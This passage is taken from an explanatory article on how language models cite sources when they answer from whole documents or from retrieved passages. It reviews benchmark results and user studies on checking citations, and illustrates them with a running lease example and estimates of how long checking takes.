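Yu and colleagues tested this with retrieved passages on three datasets from ALCE. C2-Cite++, the version trained on the best data, had an average citation F1 of 53.2. The best earlier method scored 50.3, so the 5.8% improvement the paper reports is relative and equals 2.9 points. The gap was much larger against ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which scored 32.8.

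Much of this came from the meaningful markers. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary ones, F1 fell from 75.3 to 48.8 on ASQA, but only from 29.6 to 26.1 on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. Removing the extra training on attention did more harm on QAMPARI, lowering F1 to 18.6.

These scores come from TRUE and ALCE's rules, so they can't be compared with scores on LongBench-Cite. The citations also point to whole passages. An average of token embeddings ignores word order and blurs detail. That may matter little when choosing among a few passages on different subjects, but it could matter much more with hundreds of similar sentences in a contract.

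The effect on answers also differed from what Zhang and colleagues found. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's answers were less correct when the training examples included citations than when they didn't. Correctness improved only with the new markers. Citation numbers may help a model cover a long document but help less when it has only a few passages, though the two studies also used different models and data.

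### Training in one setup and citing in the other

LongCite and SelfCite trained models to cite from whole documents, and C2-Cite trained models to cite from retrieved passages. Each paper tested its models in the setup they were trained on, so the results don't show whether one model could learn to do both.

Citention offers some indirect evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych fitted its weights on sets of about 20 separate documents, then used them to cite from whole research papers and government reports. The share of fully supported statements rose from 53.9% with the model's own citations to 72.2% with the best attention method for Qwen3-8B, and from 47.4% to 71.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

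Much of this gain didn't depend on the fitted weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, counting all attention heads equally gave 71.1%, almost the same as the best fitted method. The weights mattered more for Qwen3-8B, where equal counting gave 65.0%. The weights for combining attention with other methods transferred less well, and for both 8B models the full combination did worse than the best attention method alone. A developer who moves from retrieved passages to whole documents should refit these weights.

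### Small trained models and newer large ones

A small model trained for citation in 2024 can cite better than a model from 2026. *Reading Citations from Attention* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the LongBench-Cite prompt. The model's citation F1 was 64.6 as reported, or 61.7 with each part weighted equally, compared with 72.0 for LongCite-8B.

The newer model supported its statements about as fully as LongCite-8B but cited far more irrelevant text. Its average citation recall was 69.4 against LongCite-8B's 67.6, and its precision was 62.5 against 83.4. Its answers were better, with a correctness score of 79.3 compared with 71.7, but LongCite-8B's citations would be quicker to check.

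DeepSeek-V4-Flash isn't among the strongest models of 2026, so its score doesn't show how well the strongest would do with the same prompt. A commercial model had already outscored the small trained models by early 2025, although it used a dedicated citation feature and not just a prompt. Chuang and colleagues measured an F1 of 81.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using Anthropic's citation feature, with snippets of 89 tokens, compared with 79.1 for their best 8B model.

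The citation feature didn't split Chinese text properly at first and produced citations of about 800 tokens, so the researchers divided the documents into sentences themselves. Claude's lead over the small model came entirely from DuReader, the Chinese search questions, where Claude scored 93.2 and the small model 80.3. On the other four parts, Claude averaged 78.3 and the small model 78.8.

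## How a reader checks a cited answer

Even a model with a high citation score leaves some statements without full support, and the answer doesn't show which ones. A reader who plans to act on the answer has to check whether the cited passage exists where the citation points, whether it supports the statement, whether the surrounding text changes its meaning, and whether anything elsewhere in the source contradicts it. It makes sense to do the checks in this order because each takes longer than the one before.

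### The cited passage

A program can confirm that a cited passage exists. If the model cites a sentence number, the program can look it up immediately, but if the model writes out the quotation, the program has to search the source for it, ignoring the odd spacing and line breaks that PDFs introduce. Yeginbergen and colleagues measure how many characters and words a quotation shares with its source, which helps to distinguish copying errors from invented passages.

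Checking a citation is slightly easier when the model answers from the whole document, because one set of numbers covers the full text. With retrieved chunks, the software also has to convert a label such as "passage 3" into a place in the original document.

A citation can point to a real sentence and quote it exactly without supporting the claim. For example, an answer might claim that a tenant needs the landlord's consent to leave and cite sentence 12 of the lease, which doesn't mention consent.

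To check support, the reader should read the statement first, split it into parts, and then read the cited passage. "A tenant can end the lease on three months' notice, but not in the first year" has three parts: the right to leave, the notice period and the exception. Sentence 12 covers only the first two. Buchmann and Gurevych point out that when the cited text is incomplete like this, the reader has to search all the sources or discard an answer that may be right.

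Searching for the missing support is easier when the model answers from retrieved chunks. If it received only ten chunks, a person or a program can check them all, and if none contains the missing part, the model probably supplied it from memory. In a 200-page contract, the support could be on any page. A judge model can do a first pass in either setup, but it makes too many mistakes to be relied on for the final decision, so it is most useful for deciding which statements a person should read first.

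The wording of an answer also affects how long it takes to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 people checked answers from seven systems to 480 questions. They were quickest when the answer was mostly quotations. Checking took over 40% longer when a model had reworded those quotations without leaving anything out. The slowest answers to check were those GPT-4 had written without sources and a Google service had then found citations for, which took three times as long as the quoted ones.

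The slowest system also gave 3.1 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 for quoted answers, so its readers had more to check. Google's Gemini gave only one per sentence, but its answers still took longer to check than any the researchers built from quotations. This may be because only 15% of Gemini's sentences had full support, and a reader has to read all of the cited text to be sure that support is missing.

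However, people found the quoted answers less useful, especially when a question required combining facts. A quoted answer about the lease would reproduce sentences 12 and 31, and the tenant would have to work out that the answer is no. A developer can avoid this by having the model answer in its own words and showing the source sentences beside each statement.

### The rest of the source

Suppose sentence 13 of the lease read, "This right does not apply to a tenant who owes rent." A reader who sees only sentence 12 in a pop-up box would miss that exception. The software should therefore open the source at the cited passage, with the surrounding text visible.

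Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements by hand. When citation units were one or two sentences long, they often had to read beyond the cited text to judge a statement. When units were 16 or more sentences long, the difficulty was finding the relevant part. They describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

When a model answers from retrieved chunks and cites sentence 12, sentence 13 might be in a chunk the model never received. The reader can still find it if the software stored the position of sentence 12 in the original document. A judge model could also check each statement twice, first against the cited sentence alone and then with a few sentences on either side. If the judgment changes from supported to unsupported, the added text may contain a condition that the statement leaves out, and a person should look at it.

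Contradictions further from the cited passage are the hardest to find. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label every pair of answer and source sentences as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The model takes the full answer and source together as input, and it scored an F1 of 89.2 on contradictions. The same kind of model scored 70.0 when it labelled each pair separately, partly because a contradiction can depend on several sentences.

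The lease example would be difficult for such a program because it must infer that eight months falls within the first year to detect that sentence 31 contradicts "A tenant can leave after eight months." In the researchers' test, the F1 was 95.2 for contradictions with obvious changes, such as an added "not" or a different fact, and 85.4 for those that required inference. GPT-4o, with seven worked examples in its prompt, scored 89.5 on the obvious contradictions and 61.5 on those that required inference.

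These scores may be too optimistic for real documents. Most of the contradicting pairs in the full dataset (3,246 of 3,340) were written for the purpose, and the researchers placed these passages in separate documents, which could have made them easier to spot. When the researchers shuffled the source sentences, the model's F1 for contradictions fell to 70.4. The model found 18 of the test's 24 naturally occurring contradictions, while the version that judged single pairs found one, but these counts leave out false alarms.

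When a model answers from retrieved chunks, the developer can still run the contradiction check on the whole document, which could find an exception that the search missed. The checking model in *eTracer* takes about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the developer would have to split a long contract into parts.

### Estimating the reading

Suppose somebody asks how to end the lease, and the model gives the same three statements in both setups, shown here with the sentences that contain the evidence. A tenant can leave on three months' notice, but not in the first year (sentences 12 and 31). The notice has to be signed and sent by post (sentences 16 and 17). The tenant returns the keys on the last day (sentence 34). In the retrieved-chunk setup, the search returned four of the five eight-sentence chunks, leaving out sentences 1 to 8.

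A rough formula for the checking time is:

time = (passages to open × seconds to open one) + (words to read ÷ words read per second)

The table assumes 15 words per sentence, five seconds to open a passage and a reading speed of four words per second.

| What the citations cover | Passages to open | Sentences to read | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentences | 4 | 5 | 39 seconds |
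| The same, plus one sentence on each side | 4 | 13 | 69 seconds |
| The four retrieved chunks | 4 | 32 | 140 seconds |
| The whole lease | 1 | 40 | 155 seconds |

The first two rows are possible in either setup if the software numbers the sentences inside the retrieved chunks, so the citation unit affects this part of the work more than the setup does. Citing whole chunks saves almost no time here because the lease is short. In a contract with 4,000 sentences of the same length, checking the exact sentences would still take 39 seconds, while reading everything would take over four hours.

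Short citations can still be slow to check if they are scattered. Wang and colleagues found that, among statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, models using single-sentence units cited about nine separate sentences, and a judge model considered only 30% to 39% of them relevant. By the formula above, nine scattered sentences take 79 seconds to check, compared with 35 seconds for one block of eight.

Of these estimates, only the last row of the table includes a search for contradictions. In the lease, the model with retrieved chunks never received sentences 1 to 8, which would take the reader another 35 seconds to read. In the long contract, ten chunks of eight sentences would leave 3,920 sentences that neither the model nor the reader has read. A model given the whole contract received those sentences, though it may have overlooked the ones that mattered.

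### What products give the reader

Anthropic's citation feature gives character positions for plain-text sources, so an application can highlight the quoted words. For PDFs it gives page ranges, and the reader or the application still has to find the words on those pages.

AI search products have often cited a whole source rather than a passage, so the reader has to find the supporting sentence before checking it. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues left Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat out of their study because these products cited entire sources. In 2026, Chu and colleagues still described Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot as linking sentences to whole pages.

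Gemini did point to particular sentences, through a button for double-checking a response. Its low share of fully supported sentences shows that a citation can be precise without fully supporting the claim, though the data are from August and September 2024 and may not reflect the current product. The Google service that added citations to GPT-4's answers found full support for 43% of the sentences, but GPT-4 had written them without sources, so some may have had no supporting source to find.

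### What people catch

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of passages with whole documents. In it, 162 members of the public judged answers that a model had extracted from three science news articles. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against three paragraphs found by searching with the answer, and the third against an explanation written by an AI model.

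| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows aren't in the paper, but they follow from the two rows above if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

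People given the three paragraphs took 28% less time, with no clear loss of accuracy. They may have caught more errors, but they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were somewhat more accurate, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI explanations were quickest to use, but people who relied on them missed most of the wrong answers.

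Many of the planted errors, such as placing a study in Canada instead of Scotland, were probably easy to spot once a reader had the right paragraph. It is harder to spot that the lease answer leaves out the first-year rule, because the retrieved text appears to confirm the answer.

Other studies suggest that reading less saves time. Eight researchers in *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) answered questions about inconsistencies in scientific papers, which is a different task from checking cited answers. Their median time was 145 seconds with the relevant extract and 169 seconds with the whole paper. They did the whole-paper questions last, so practice may have narrowed the gap. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), links from a text to the data behind it cut the average checking time from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes.

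People who check faster can miss more errors. *HoT* (2025) tested 63 students on answers to maths and reading questions, with or without highlights that linked facts in the answer to the question text. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised the share of right answers that students accepted from 79% to 84%. However, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72% to 55%. On these figures, highlights improve students' overall accuracy only when more than about three quarters of the answers are right, and even then students accept more wrong answers.

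Chu and colleagues tested highlights in the source itself. Thirty people decided whether to use each sentence of an answer unchanged. For 20 of the 35 sentences, the source contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, and the right decision was not to use the sentence.

| What readers had | Contradicted sentences they rejected |
|---|---|
| The source, with no highlights | 27.9% |
| The source, with supporting sentences in green | 23.4% |
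| The source, with contradicting sentences also in red | 51.9% |

Ordinary citations show only support, like the green highlights in the second row. Those highlights didn't help people notice contradictions, and the researchers suspect that they make people think there is nothing else to read. The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% is too small to confirm this with 30 people. Even with the red highlights, people accepted almost half of the contradicted sentences, though some may have seen the conflict and decided that the sentence was still usable. Human annotators chose all the highlights, so highlights from a program that makes mistakes would probably help less.

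Some readers hardly look at the source. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), people who used a document chatbot opened a median of two source papers and often asked the chatbot questions instead. One of them said that scrolling through its answers had "funneled me into agreement". Only two people asked it for contradictory evidence.

These studies varied what the reader saw but not how much text the model had when it answered, so they don't show whether the whole-document or the retrieved-chunk setup helps people check answers faster or catch more errors. Wang and colleagues didn't measure checking effort, and they call the trade-off between a model's citation quality and human checking an open question.

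A developer could run the missing test by giving the same questions to both setups and adding some answers with known errors, including omitted exceptions. The test should record time, errors caught and whether people opened the citations. To measure citation use, the developer could count hovers and clicks on references, as *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) did with 12 students and nine AI systems.

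### Support and cause

These checks all test whether the source supports the answer, which researchers call corroborative attribution. Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused the model to write the statement. A reader can judge support by reading the source, but finding the cause requires changing the model's input and measuring the effect, as ContextCite does by removing parts of the input.

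The text that supports an answer may not be what caused the model to give it. Sentence 12 may support an answer that came from the model's training. Text can also cause an answer without supporting it. Suppose another lease requires two months' notice and makes rent payable every three months. If the model wrongly gives the notice period as three months, and the mistake disappears when the rent clause is removed, then the rent clause caused the answer. Knowing this wouldn't help the tenant, but it would help a developer find the source of the error.

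In practice, passages that influence a model's answer often also support it. Chuang and colleagues found that citations ContextCite chose only for their effect on the model also scored well for support, with an F1 of 64.3 even with 32 removal tests per statement instead of 256.

A cited passage can support an answer without having influenced it. This is clearest in post-hoc citation, where a model answers from memory and a search then attaches a passage. If the model had the whole document, the passage may have influenced the answer, but the citation isn't evidence that it did. Google said in its documentation that the sources Gemini cited weren't necessarily the ones it had used.

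Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 choose quotations first and then write its answer from them, so that the text cited in support of the answer was more likely to be the text the model had used to write it. Between 95% and 100% of the citations supported at least part of the sentence they were attached to. A model can still add something from memory as it rewrites the quotations, so the reader has to check that the quotations cover the whole statement.

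A reader who only wants to know whether the lease has a three-month notice period just needs the cited passage to support the answer. Whether the model based its answer on that passage matters more when people rely on statements they haven't checked. A letting agent might check three of an answer's 20 citations, find them all correct and assume that the model based the rest on the lease too. If it answered from general knowledge instead, the three correct citations may only show that those terms are common, and the unchecked statements could be wrong wherever the lease is unusual. The agent would also need to know the answer's source to explain what a decision was based on, or to trust that the answer will change when the lease does.

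Testing which text caused a statement takes much less computation with retrieved chunks than with a whole document. For one statement, 32 removal tests could mean processing up to 3.2 million tokens with a 100,000-token contract, compared with at most 128,000 with 4,000 tokens of retrieved text.
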